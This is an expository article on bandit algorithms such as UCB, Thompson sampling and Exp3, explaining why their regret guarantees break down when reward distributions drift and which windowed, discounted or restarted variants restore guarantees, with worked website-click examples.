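# Why performance guarantees for adaptive learning systems fail when the environment drifts, and how deployed systems can be monitored for it

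## What a performance guarantee for an adaptive system promises

An adaptive learning system learns from the results of its decisions while it is still making them. A website may try several advertisements and gradually favour the ones that visitors click, and a clinical trial may steer new patients towards the treatment that seems to work. Mathematicians have proved performance guarantees for the simplest of these systems, called bandit algorithms. Such a guarantee is an upper limit on how much reward the algorithm can lose, over a given number of decisions, compared with always choosing the best option.

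Many proofs of performance guarantees assume that the environment stays the same while the system learns. Real environments often drift, meaning that outcomes, inputs or constraints change over time, as when tastes shift, competitors appear or a budget shrinks. Understanding a guarantee's claim and assumptions is necessary to judge how drift affects it and what operators should monitor.

### The bandit problem and regret

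Suppose a website shows each visitor one of two messages, A or B, and records whether the visitor clicks. Half of all visitors would click on A and 30% would click on B, rates that are high for the web but keep the arithmetic easy. Always showing A would get the most clicks on average, but the site's operators don't know the rates. They can learn about B only by showing it, and they never find out what a visitor who saw one message would have done with the other.

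This is a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options in which the chooser sees only the outcome of the option chosen. Each option is called an arm, after "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. Playing an arm yields a reward, here 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. An arm's mean reward is its expected reward per play, which is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. An arm's gap is the difference between its mean and the best mean, so B has a gap of 0.2. The difficulty is dividing the rounds between exploration (playing an arm to learn about it) and exploitation (playing the arm that looks best so far).

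Regret measures how well an algorithm handles this. Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a, μmax for the highest mean, and a(t) for the arm that the algorithm plays in round t. After T rounds,

Regret(T) = T · μmax − [ μ(a(1)) + μ(a(2)) + … + μ(a(T)) ].

The formula uses mean rewards instead of the clicks that actually came in, which takes luck out of the comparison and keeps regret from going negative. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives a second way of writing it, which most of the proofs use:

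Regret(T) = sum over all arms of (gap of the arm) × (number of times the algorithm played it).

On the website, regret is 0.2 times the number of visitors who saw B, so proving that regret stays small also proves that the algorithm seldom plays the wrong arm.

If the means can move, the benchmark needs more care. One option is to keep comparing with the best fixed arm, meaning the single arm with the highest total over all T rounds. The stricter option is dynamic regret, which compares the algorithm with the best arm of each moment. With μₜ(a) for the mean of arm a in round t,

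Dynamic regret(T) = sum over t of [ highest μₜ(a) over all arms − μₜ(a(t)) ].

The two kinds of regret can differ a lot. If the click rates of A and B trade places halfway through 10,000 visitors, a site that showed only A would get 4,000 clicks on average, and so would a site that showed only B. Showing only A therefore has zero regret against the best fixed arm. But its dynamic regret is 1,000 clicks, because it loses an average of 0.2 clicks on each of the last 5,000 visitors.

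### Two algorithms: UCB and Thompson sampling

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, starts by playing each arm once. From then on it computes an index for every arm in every round,

index(a) = m(a) + √( 2 log t / n(a) ),

and plays the arm with the highest index. Here m(a) is the average reward from arm a so far, n(a) is the number of times the algorithm has played it, and log is the natural logarithm. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. As *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains, an arm can have a high index because its average is good or because it has had few plays, and either is a sensible reason to play it.

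Suppose 120 visitors have come. Of these, 100 saw A and 50 clicked, while 20 saw B and 7 clicked. The index of A is 0.50 plus a bonus of 0.31, or 0.81. The index of B is 0.35 plus a bonus of 0.69, or 1.04. UCB therefore shows B to the next visitor, although B has the worse record. Each play of B shrinks its bonus. Between plays, the bonus grows slowly with log t, so UCB never drops an arm permanently but returns to a poor one more and more rarely.

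Thompson sampling, introduced in Thompson's 1933 paper about clinical trials, relies on randomness instead. It plays each arm with the probability that that arm is the best, given the data so far. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) sets out the version for rewards of 0 or 1. For each arm, the algorithm keeps a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each click rate from 0 to 1 is. The curve starts flat, as Beta(1,1). A click adds one to the first parameter, and a missed click adds one to the second. Each round, the algorithm draws one random value from each arm's curve and plays the arm with the largest draw.

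After the same 120 visitors, the site would have the distributions Beta(51,51) for A and Beta(8,14) for B, and B would win the draw about one time in ten. As data accumulate, the distributions narrow and B wins less often. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) notes that the frequency of exploratory plays goes to zero as the method converges on the best arm.

### The logarithmic guarantee

In a stationary environment, where outcome distributions do not change, the expected regret of both algorithms grows only as fast as log T. For UCB, the core of the argument is that the bonus is wide enough that, with high probability, every arm's true mean stays within one bonus of its running average in every round. When this holds, A's index is at least its true mean of 0.5, and B's index is at most 0.3 plus two bonuses. UCB shows B only when B has the higher index, which requires two bonuses on B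 to cover the gap. Setting 2√(2 log T / n) equal to the gap and solving for n limits B to 8 log T / gap² plays. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) proves a theorem with the same factor of 8 for this bonus, plus a small constant.

The factor is pessimistic because it allows B's average to be too high by a full bonus. Later in a run, the averages are usually close to their true values and A's bonus is almost zero, so B gets another turn only while its bonus is at least as large as the gap. That limits B to about 2 log T / gap² turns, which matches the leading term of a refined analysis that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi credit to Garivier and Cappé. For a gap of 0.2, the limit is 50 log T.

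| Expected showings of the worse message | 10,000 visitors | 1,000,000 visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin for each visitor | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| UCB, bound with factor 8 | about 1,840 | about 2,760 |
| UCB, leading term with factor 2 | about 460 | about 690 |
| Lower limit for rates of 0.5 and 0.3 (leading term) | about 110 | about 170 |

So 990,000 further visitors add only about 230 showings of B to the leading term. The expected loss rises from 92 to 138 clicks, while choosing by coin toss would by then have lost 100,000.

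The last row comes from a theorem that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985. Any algorithm that does well on every stationary click-or-no-click problem must, in the long run, play a worse arm at least log T / kl times. Here kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily two distributions can be told apart from data, and it is 0.082 for click rates of 0.3 and 0.5. Logarithmic exploration is therefore about the minimum for any good algorithm on stationary problems, and UCB and Thompson sampling do not explore much more than that. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that Thompson sampling attains essentially the same regret bound as UCB.

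These figures assume a gap of 0.2, which is large. With a gap of 0.02, the leading term is a hundred times bigger, about 46,000 plays, so the bound is uninformative for a run of 10,000 visitors. However, each play adds little regret when the gap is small, and a second bound holds whatever the gaps are. It limits UCB's expected regret to the order of √(K T log T) for K arms. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* shows that no algorithm can improve on √(K T) in the worst case, so this bound is also nearly tight.

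The guarantee also concerns an average over many hypothetical runs, so a company, which has only one, could meet every assumption of the theorem and still lose heavily. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that a single run of UCB can lose an amount proportional to T, and that the probability of such a run falls only polynomially, not exponentially, as T grows.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, or at least that extreme values are rare, but this is rarely a problem when the reward is a click. Four other assumptions matter more here.

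- The mean reward of each arm never changes. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) states the Bayesian version: chance draws the parameter that governs the environment once, before the game begins, and it then stays fixed throughout.
- Rewards are independent. Once the site knows the true click rate of A, one visitor's click carries no further information about the next visitor's.
- Outcomes do not depend on earlier choices. Showing A a thousand times does not make the next visitor any less likely to click on it.
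- The constraints stay fixed. In the basic model there are none, so every arm is available in every round and no budget runs out. Advertising already strains this, since the pool of ads can change and an ad may have a cap on how often it can appear.

Of these assumptions, independence can be relaxed considerably, as long as the expected reward, given everything that has happened so far, depends only on the arm being played. The assumption that the means are constant is much harder to relax. UCB's bonus is calculated from how far the average of an arm's past rewards is likely to lie from its mean, and this calculation is valid only if every past reward, however old, is a sample of the same quantity.

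### Kinds of drift

A mean can move in more than one way, and the differences matter for both algorithms and alarms. In abrupt drift, the easiest kind to describe, the reward distributions stay fixed for a while and then change at unknown times called breakpoints. Garivier and Moulines (2008) study this case in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*. One of their motivating examples is a website that picks news stories for its visitors, whose interests change over time.

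Gradual drift has no distinct moments of change, or has one in every round, so it needs a different measure from abrupt drift, as *Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Stationary Means* (Jones, Brennan and colleagues, 2021) explains. Abrupt drift is measured by the number of changes, and gradual drift by the total variation, which is the sum over all rounds of the largest change in any arm's mean. If the click rate of A falls by 0.2 overnight, that is one change and a total variation of 0.2. If it falls by 0.0001 per visitor over 2,000 visitors, the total variation is still 0.2, but the count is 2,000, so a guarantee in terms of the count would be nearly worthless.

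In cyclical drift, the environment returns to earlier conditions. Jones and colleagues give the example of a music service where love songs are popular in February, party music in summer and holiday music in winter. No single song is right all year, so they argue that dynamic regret is the fairer measure. Cycles also complicate the obvious remedy of forgetting old data, because last December's data may be the best guide to this December.

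In all of these cases the world changes independently of what the learner does. *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings* (Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò, 2024) includes this independence in its description of non-stationary bandits. But a system can also cause the drift it faces. Visitors who have seen message A twenty times may stop noticing it, so A loses its appeal because the algorithm favoured it. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a related model, the Markovian bandit, in which an arm changes state only when the learner plays it. When the system causes the drift, even regret becomes hard to define. If the site had always shown B, the click rates would have changed differently, so the recorded rates do not show what B would have earned.

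Constraints can change even when rewards do not. Suppose the site may show A to at most 6,000 of its 10,000 visitors. The best plan shows A to 6,000 visitors and B to the rest, for an expected 4,200 clicks. If the cap drops to 3,000, the best plan yields an expected 3,600 clicks, although a chart of the two messages' click rates would show no change. A system that kept showing A to 6,000 visitors would still get an expected 4,200 clicks, but it would break the new limit. Problems with constraints therefore need a measure of violations alongside regret.

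### Stochastic and adversarial environments

Theorists classify environments by how rewards are generated. In a stochastic environment, each arm has a probability distribution, and every play of that arm draws a reward from it. The distributions are fixed unless stated otherwise, and the log T guarantee applies to this setting. In an adversarial environment, rewards need not come from any distribution. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a rigged casino whose owner sets the payoff of every machine in every round, as maliciously as he likes. An "oblivious" adversary sets payoffs without regard to the player's choices, while a non-oblivious one may react to them, so the non-oblivious case includes drift caused by the system itself.

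An adversary who knows a deterministic rule such as UCB can work out which of two arms it will play in each round, then set that arm's reward to 0 and the other's to 1. After T rounds, the player has earned nothing, while one of the arms has had rewards totaling at least T/2. This is why algorithms for adversarial environments choose their arms at random.

Most drift in practice falls somewhere between a fixed distribution and rewards chosen by a malicious adversary. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* lists models for these intermediate cases, including a constrained adversary who can change the rewards only a few times, only a little per round, or only up to some total amount. The usual adversarial guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards, but it compares the algorithm only with the best fixed arm, so it offers less protection against change than the word "adversarial" suggests. In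 the example where A and B trade places halfway, an algorithm could satisfy the guarantee perfectly and still get 1,000 fewer clicks than someone who switched messages at the right moment.

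## Why the proofs fail when rewards drift

### The step that breaks in the UCB proof

The proof of UCB's log T guarantee works only while every arm's true mean lies within that arm's confidence interval, which extends one bonus above and below its running average. According to a lemma in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), if the intervals contain the true means, the regret of a single round is at most the width of the played arm's interval.

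To show that they do, with high probability, the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. This limits how far the average of n independent, bounded observations is likely to stray from its expected value. In a stationary environment, the expected value of an arm's running average is the arm's mean. If the mean has moved, the expected value is instead an average of the means that the arm had on the occasions when UCB played it. Write M(a) for this average of past means, m(a) for the running average and μₜ(a) for the present mean. Then

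m(a) − μₜ(a) = [ m(a) − M(a) ] + [ M(a) − μₜ(a) ].

The first bracket is random noise, which Hoeffding's inequality still bounds because it doesn't require the observations to share a mean. The second bracket is the difference between the average of the arm's past means and its present mean, which Garivier and Moulines call the bias. The proof fails because UCB's bonus doesn't account for this bias. Its confidence interval is for the average of past means, but the regret of the next round depends on the present mean.

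In a stationary environment, confidence intervals rarely fail. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a slightly different bonus, for which the chance of failure in round t is 1/t³ for any given number of past plays. After a large change in rewards, an interval can fail in every round for thousands of rounds.

If a neglected arm improves, its mean may rise above its confidence interval, and UCB then overlooks what is now the best arm. If the leading arm gets worse, its mean may fall below its interval, and UCB keeps playing it even though it is no longer the best. In *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) call the first problem "infrequent sampling" and the second "belief inertia". The distinction is useful because more exploration helps much more with the first than with the second.

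### When a neglected arm improves

In the earlier website example, half of the visitors shown message A click on it, compared with 30% of those shown message B. To leading order, UCB shows B to about 50 log t of the first t visitors. In a run of a million visitors, it shows B only about 35 times in the second half, or about once every 14,000 visitors.

Suppose B's click rate jumps to 0.7 just after one of these showings, and the next showing comes 14,000 visitors later. In the meantime the site loses 0.2 clicks per visitor, or 2,800 clicks. That is about twenty times what UCB would lose over the whole million visitors if nothing changed. The operators would see no sign of a problem in their data, because A's click rate hasn't changed.

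*Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to the same behaviour that gives an algorithm its strong guarantee when rewards are stationary. The algorithm keeps its regret low by rarely playing arms that look poor, so it collects very little data that could show that one of them has improved.

Once UCB tries B again, recovery can be quick, because a click raises B's index and UCB then shows B to the next visitor. Most of the lost clicks come from the wait before that retry, and the wait gets longer the longer UCB has been running. The number of times UCB shows B grows like log t, so the typical gap between showings grows in proportion to t.

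### When the leading arm gets worse

Here the algorithm has plenty of data, but most of it is out of date. Suppose 10,000 visitors have seen A and 5,000 of them clicked. A's click rate then falls to 0.1, while B's stays at 0.3. A's confidence interval at that moment runs from about 0.46 to 0.54, nowhere near the new rate. After n more showings, A's running average will be about

(5,000 + 0.1 n) / (10,000 + n).

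A's average falls to 0.3 only when n reaches 10,000. A rule that always played the arm with the higher average would therefore show A to another 10,000 visitors, losing 0.2 clicks per visitor, or 2,000 clicks in all. The delay equals the number of times A was shown before the change, so if A had been shown 100,000 times, the rule would take another 100,000 showings to switch.

This calculation ignores the exploration bonus, which shortens the delay. B has had few showings, so its bonus is large enough to lift its index above A's well before the averages cross. If both messages get exactly their average number of clicks, UCB shows A to about 6,700 of the first 10,000 visitors after the fall, for a loss of about 1,340 clicks. After about 8,000 visitors, UCB starts showing B more often than A. But every showing of B shrinks its bonus, so UCB keeps returning to A. A's average takes about 30,000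 visitors to fall to 0.3, and by then UCB has given A the full 10,000 extra showings.

Jones and colleagues ran UCB on a more extreme example, in which one arm gave all the reward in the first half of the run and the other gave all of it in the second. After the switch, UCB soon had an accurate estimate for the arm that had become good, but its estimate for the other arm remained out of date. By the end of the run, UCB had played the two arms about equally often.

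More exploration does not solve this. Mendelson and Tadmor prove it for ε-greedy, an algorithm that picks a random arm with a fixed probability ε and otherwise plays the arm with the highest average. For every choice of ε, they construct a problem with a single change on which the regret is at least T/8. When ε is very small, they place the change right after the opening rounds, and the algorithm takes a long time to try the new best arm. When ε is larger, they place the change midway through the run. The algorithm tries the new best arm regularly, but the old best arm keeps the highest average for so long that most plays go to the wrong arm.

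They also show that a single change in rewards can make UCB's regret grow in proportion to T, however its parameters are set. In their example, two arms give no reward for 190 rounds, after which one gives 0.38 per play and the other gives 1. UCB settles on the arm that gives 0.38 because that arm's index jumps after the change and stays above the better arm's for the rest of the run.

Mendelson and Tadmor chose these rewards to make the algorithms fail, so the examples do not show how often such failures occur. They do show that more exploration alone can't protect an algorithm that weighs all its data equally. The algorithm also has to reduce the influence of old data, for instance by using only a recent window or by discounting older rewards.

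### A lower bound for every algorithm

Garivier and Moulines proved in 2008 that no algorithm can keep the log T guarantee and still catch every change in time. Their theorem applies to any policy, meaning any rule for choosing the next arm from past plays and rewards. It compares the policy's regret in a stationary world with its dynamic regret in a copy of that world containing one hidden change.

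1. Start with a stationary problem in which arm 1 is the best and arm K is worse. Let N be the expected number of times that the policy plays arm K in T rounds.
2. Divide the T rounds into M epochs of equal length, so that each lasts T/M rounds.
3. Pick one epoch at random. During that epoch only, raise the mean of arm K to a level δ above the mean of arm 1, and leave everything else alone. The changed world has at most two breakpoints, one at each end of the epoch.
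4. Measure how much evidence of the change the policy can collect. Only plays of arm K during the altered epoch provide any, because every other reward has the same distribution in both worlds. Each such play contributes α, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between arm K's old and new reward distributions. In the stationary world, the policy plays arm K an average of N/M times per epoch, so the expected evidence is about αN/M.
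5. Choose M in proportion to αN, which holds the evidence to a fixed small amount. The policy then can't reliably tell the altered epoch from an ordinary one, and it spends a good part of the epoch on other arms. Each of those rounds costs at least δ. The expected loss is therefore at least a constant times the length of the epoch, and that length is proportional to T/N.
6. Every play of arm K in the stationary world costs the gap between arm 1 and arm K. N is therefore at most the stationary regret divided by that gap.

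Putting the last two steps together gives

regret in the changed world ≥ C · T / (regret in the stationary world),

where C depends on the reward distributions but not on T. The theorem requires N to be larger than a small constant and smaller than a fixed fraction of T. It holds for the average over all possible positions of the altered epoch, so at least one position is that bad or worse.

The website example shows why such a policy is unlikely to detect a change. We can divide the second half of the million-visitor run into 70 epochs of about 7,000 visitors each. UCB shows B only about 35 times in that half, so on average at least 35 of the epochs pass without B being shown. If B's click rate rises to 0.7 during one epoch picked at random, there is at least an even chance that UCB doesn't show B during that epoch. Missing the whole epoch means losing about 1,400 clicks, so the expected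 loss is at least 700 clicks. In a stationary run, UCB would lose about 138 clicks over the full million visitors.

The better a policy does in the stationary world, the worse its guarantee in the changed one:

| Regret in the stationary world | Least possible order of regret in the changed world | Both values for T = 1,000,000, with C set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| log T | T / log T | 14 and 72,000 |
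| T^(1/3) | T^(2/3) | 100 and 10,000 |
| √T | √T | 1,000 and 1,000 |

Setting C to 1 makes the rows easy to compare but exaggerates the losses. Jones and colleagues prove a version, taken from Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook, for two arms with normally distributed noise. In that version, C is 1/22 if T is large enough.

The product of the two regrets is at least C · T, so the larger is at least √(C · T). Every policy therefore has regret of at least order √T in at least one of the two worlds.

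Stationary problems have a similar √(K T) limit, but they reach it only when the gaps between the arms shrink as T grows, until the arms are almost impossible to tell apart. Garivier and Moulines point out that their bound keeps these gaps fixed. Hidden changes therefore remove the logarithmic guarantee even on easy problems, where one arm is clearly better than the rest.

The √T floor is too low for environments that change many times. Huang and colleagues call it loose because it ignores the number of changes. They prove a floor of order √(K T S) for K arms and S changes, so quadrupling the number of changes roughly doubles the unavoidable regret in the worst case. For problems with fixed gaps, they also derive a floor that grows only like log T when the number of changes is fixed. They suspect no algorithm can attain it, because their proof would hold even for an algorithm given the exact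 time of each change, and they think reacting to unknown changes is the hardest part of the problem.

### How far the lower bound reaches

The theorem shows that a policy can't have both logarithmic regret in a stationary world and good protection against a hidden improvement. This is a worst-case result over the timing of a change, so it doesn't predict how drift will affect a particular system. The proof places the improvement where the policy is unlikely to sample. In practice, B might improve just before UCB was due to show it again, and the site would lose very little. If A's click rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while B stays at 0.3, the change does no harm because A was already the best choice.

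The bound also applies only to dynamic regret. A policy that misses a short improvement can still have low regret against the best fixed arm, so an operator who tracks only that measure would not notice the miss.

Some kinds of drift rule out the construction. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, explain that it depends on one arm improving "surreptitiously" while the policy plays another. They describe two settings in which other researchers have proved logarithmic regret despite drift. In one, every arm changes significantly at each breakpoint, so the algorithm can detect the change from whichever arm it is playing. In the other, arms can only get worse, so a neglected arm can't improve. The algorithms in these results restart or shorten their records in response to the data. Ordinary UCB does neither, so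 even in these settings it can keep playing a leading arm after that arm has declined.

Gradual drift can be at least as harmful as a sudden change. *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) gives a lower bound on regret of order T^((β+1)/(2β+1)), where β describes how smoothly the means move. The order is T^(2/3) when β = 1, which limits only how steeply a mean can rise or fall, and T^(3/5) when β = 2, which also limits how suddenly the slope can change. Smoother drift lowers the bound towards √T, but never below it. These bounds are higher than the one for a single hidden change because the proof lets the best arm keep changing throughout the run.

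*A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, a paper about arms whose rewards decline, argues that real environments are rarely adversarial and that algorithms built for adversarial ones are too conservative for practical use. This objection to designing for the worst case has some force here too. To guard against an unnoticed improvement, Besson and colleagues suggest playing every arm about once in √(K T / S) rounds. With two messages (K), a million visitors (T) and one change (S), that means showing the apparently worse message to about one visitor in 1,400, ignoring constants. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the neglected message is to improve, and the theorem doesn't provide that probability.

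### Thompson sampling and reinforcement learning

The lower bound holds for randomised policies, so it applies to Thompson sampling. Because Thompson sampling has logarithmic regret when rewards are stationary, it must have regret of order T / log T in some environment where rewards change.

Like UCB, it also has trouble when the leading option's click rate falls. After 10,000 showings of A and 5,000 clicks, the Beta distribution for A's click rate has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.005. If the true rate then falls to 0.1, the mean comes down as slowly as the running average did. After another 10,000 showings, the mean is 0.3, a click rate that A never had, yet the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.003.

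*BAM* (Nassar, Brennan and colleagues, 2022) explains how Bayesian updating can produce this false confidence. The standard update assumes that the unknown parameter stays fixed, so it treats every observation as information about the same quantity. When rewards are normally distributed with known variance, the width of the resulting distribution depends only on the number of observations. Data that contradict the old estimate therefore narrow the distribution as much as data that agree with it. In the paper's bandit experiment, each arm switched between two values at its own times, so a previously poor arm could become the best. Thompson sampling failed to track the arms' current values and lost heavily, while UCB did better because it explored more.

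Thompson sampling can also explore the wrong things because it ignores how soon new information will lose its value, as Liu, Kuang and Van Roy point out in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022). If a message's click rate jumps unpredictably every few minutes, anything the site learns about it will soon be useless, so the site has little reason to show the message just to learn its current rate. Thompson sampling will still explore it if the rate is uncertain enough.

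The step that fails in the UCB proof has a counterpart in reinforcement learning, where an action affects both the immediate reward and the next state. Algorithms there often estimate transition probabilities, the chances that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) shows that, under drift, the usual method estimates an average of past transition probabilities, much as UCB's running average estimates an average of past mean rewards.

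Drift in transition probabilities can do more harm than drift in a bandit problem. An average of an arm's past means lies between the lowest and highest of them, but an average of past transition probabilities can describe a world unlike any that ever existed. For example, suppose two rooms are connected by two doors, one open on odd days and the other on even days. A robot that happened to try each door only on days when it was shut would conclude that there was no way through, even though there was one every day.

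*Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an earlier version of the same work, proves a result of this kind using the diameter of an environment. The diameter is the expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the best route, for the pair of states where this takes longest. When an algorithm uses only the last W rounds of data, the diameter of its estimated environment can grow in proportion to W, even if the diameters of the real environments are bounded. Discarding old data is therefore not always enough when the transition probabilities drift. Both versions address this by adding an extra margin to the confidence region, so that the algorithm also considers environments further from the average of its data, including ones that allow transitions absent from that data.

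## Guarantees that hold under drift and what they cost

### Forgetting old data

In a bandit problem with abrupt changes, an algorithm that forgets old data can regain a guarantee. Garivier and Moulines analysed two such algorithms, both variants of UCB. Sliding-window UCB computes its index from the last W rounds only:

index(a) = m_W(a) + √( ξ log(min(t, W)) / n_W(a) ).

m_W(a) is the average reward from arm a in those rounds, and n_W(a) is the number of times the algorithm played arm a in them. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ξ is a constant above 1/2. With ξ = 2, the bonus matches that of ordinary UCB, except that the logarithm stops growing once t reaches W.

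Discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed, keeps every reward but gives older ones less weight. A reward from s rounds ago has weight γ^s, where γ is slightly below 1. Write N(a) for the total weight of the rounds in which the algorithm played arm a, m(a) for the weighted average of its rewards, and N for the total weight over all arms. Then

index(a) = m(a) + 2 √( ξ log N / N(a) ).

The total weight N never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of rounds the algorithm remembers.

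The proof for ordinary UCB failed because old rewards bias its averages. Once W rounds have passed since the last breakpoint, a sliding window holds only rewards from after the change, so the bias is zero and the usual argument works again. Discounting never removes the bias completely, but after enough rounds the bias is smaller than half the bonus, and the other half covers random noise.

Suppose message A has been leading for a long time when its click rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the algorithm uses a window of the last 430 visitors, all of whom saw A. A's average falls to 0.3 after another 215 showings. With an ordinary running average, when the click rate fell after 10,000 showings, the average took another 10,000 to reach 0.3.

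Forgetting also makes the algorithm return to B more often, because B's bonus rises as its old showings drop out of the window. If the click rates stay at 0.5 and 0.3, with ξ = 2, the two indices are equal when about 81 of the last 430 visitors have seen B. The site would then show B to about 1,900 of 10,000 visitors and lose about 380 clicks. For ordinary UCB, the leading term was 460 showings and 92 lost clicks. The site would lose the extra clicks even if the click rates never changed.

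### Choosing the window

For sliding-window UCB, Garivier and Moulines bound the expected number of times the algorithm plays an arm while another arm is better. With S breakpoints in T rounds, this number is at most

C · T log W / W + S · W + log² W,

where C is about 4ξ / gap² plus a small constant. The gap here is the smallest difference between the arm and the best arm during the periods when the arm is not the best.

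The first term comes from repeated exploration, because the algorithm has to relearn in each of the run's T/W windows that the arm is worse. The second term allows for W rounds of wrong choices after each breakpoint, while the window still contains old data. A longer window makes the first term smaller and the second larger.

To balance them, Garivier and Moulines set W to 2√(T log T / S). For 10,000 rounds and two breakpoints, that is 2√(92,103 / 2), or about 430 rounds. The bound then grows like √(S T log T), which for a fixed number of breakpoints is above the √T floor by only a factor of √(log T). For discounted UCB, they set γ to 1 − √(S/T)/4. In the same example, γ is about 0.9965, a memory of about 280 rounds, and the bound is larger by another factor of √(log T).

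The formula for W leaves out the gap, which is acceptable for a statement about growth rates but can mislead in a short run. With a gap of 0.2, ξ = 2 and W = 430, the first term alone is about 28,000 plays, more than the run's 10,000 visitors, so the theorem is uninformative in this case. Smaller gaps need longer windows, and operators seldom know the gap in advance.

They seldom know the number of breakpoints either. The table below shows the bound for a run of a million visitors with 16 breakpoints when operators tune the window for 1, 16 or 256 breakpoints. The calculation sets C to 4, the value for which the formula gives the best window. It also replaces log W with log T and omits the small last term.

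| Breakpoints the operators expect | Window | Plays lost to repeated exploration | Plays lost after breakpoints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,430 | 7,400 | 118,900 | 126,400 |
| 16 (correct) | 1,860 | 29,700 | 29,700 | 59,500 |
| 256 | 465 | 118,900 | 7,400 | 126,400 |

A guess that is wrong by a factor of r in either direction multiplies this simplified bound by (√r + 1/√r)/2. Being wrong by a factor of 4 increases the bound by only 25%, but being wrong by a factor of 100 makes it about five times as large.

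In practice, underestimating the number of changes may do less harm than the table suggests, because the algorithm often switches arms before the window has completely refilled, as in the example with 215 showings. But operators who expect no changes at all would set W to T, which turns the algorithm back into ordinary UCB.

### Competing with the best fixed arm

The usual adversarial guarantee bounds regret only against the best fixed arm, and it requires no information about drift. Exp3 is a standard algorithm with this guarantee.

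On the website, Exp3 keeps an estimated total loss for each message, counting a visitor who doesn't click as a loss of 1. If it showed a message with probability p and the visitor didn't click, it adds 1/p to that message's total. It then shows each message with probability proportional to exp(−η × total), where η controls how strongly past losses affect the choice.

Dividing by p corrects for observing only one message's outcome per visitor. If Exp3 shows a message a tenth of the time, it multiplies each observed loss for that message by ten, so the message's estimated total loss is right on average. This holds however the click rates change, because Exp3 estimates the sum of past losses, which does not require the losses to share a mean.

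Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that, with a suitable η, the expected regret of Exp3 against the best fixed arm is at most √(2 K T log K). For two messages (K) and 10,000 visitors (T), the bound is about 167 clicks. The drawback is that in a stationary run, regret may grow like √T instead of log T.

The guarantee's value depends on how well the best fixed arm does. In the earlier example where A and B trade places halfway, it ensures only about 3,830 clicks on average, compared with 5,000 for switching at the right moment. If they trade places every 100 visitors, the best fixed message still gets 4,000 clicks, the same as choosing a message by coin toss for each visitor.

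An extension called EXP3.S has a bound on dynamic regret. In every round it gives each arm a small share of the total weight, so that an arm with a bad record can recover quickly. Garivier and Moulines quote a bound for it of

2√(e − 1) · √( K T (S log(K T) + e) ).

For two messages, 10,000 visitors and two breakpoints, the bound is about 1,760 clicks. Unlike the bound for sliding-window UCB, it doesn't get worse when the gap is small. But operators must again know the number of breakpoints when they set the algorithm's parameters.

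### A budget for total movement

For gradual drift, a guarantee in terms of total variation, the total movement of the mean rewards, is more useful than one in terms of breakpoints. In *Stochastic Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) cap this total at V, which they call the variation budget.

Their algorithm restarts Exp3 at fixed intervals, which turns its guarantee against the best fixed arm into a guarantee on dynamic regret.

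1. Divide the run into batches of D rounds and start a fresh copy of Exp3 in each. Within a batch, its regret against the best fixed arm is at most √(2 K D log K). Over all T/D batches, that adds up to T√(2 K log K / D).
2. Let v be the total movement of the means within one batch. The arm that was best at the start of the batch can later be worse than the current best by at most 2v, because its own mean can fall by v while another rises by v. Over the batch, the difference is at most 2vD.
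3. Adding this up over all batches gives at most 2VD. Dynamic regret is therefore at most T√(2 K log K / D) + 2VD.

Longer batches reduce the first term and increase the second. With the best choice of D, the total grows like (K V log K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Besbes, Gur and Zeevi also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case, apart from the logarithmic factor.

For two messages, a million visitors and a budget of 1, the best batch length is about 5,600 visitors, and the bound on the loss is about 33,000 clicks. A budget eight times as large would double the bound. With the budget unchanged, eight times as many visitors would quadruple the bound, so the bound on the loss per visitor would halve.

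The drift determines which measure gives the better bound. If A's click rate falls by 0.2 in one step during a run of a million visitors, the bound based on the number of changes is about 1,400 clicks and the bound based on total movement is about 5,800, ignoring constants. If the same fall happens in 2,000 small steps, the first bound rises to about 45,000 clicks, while the second stays at about 5,800.

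### When changes keep coming

These guarantees are useful for long runs because regret grows more slowly than T, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero. That requires changes to become rarer as the run goes on. If changes arrive at a constant rate r, the number of breakpoints is S = rT, and the regret bound √(S T) becomes √r · T, which is proportional to T.

For this case, Garivier and Moulines suggest a window of 2√(−log r / r) rounds, which no longer depends on T. The bound is of order T√(−r log r). With one change per thousand visitors, the window is about 166 visitors and, ignoring constants, the bound is about 8% of all rounds, however long the system runs.

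No algorithm can avoid this in the worst case, because the lower bound of order √(K T S) also becomes proportional to T when S = rT. After each change, an algorithm needs some minimum number of rounds to find the new best arm, and the number of changes grows with the length of the run.

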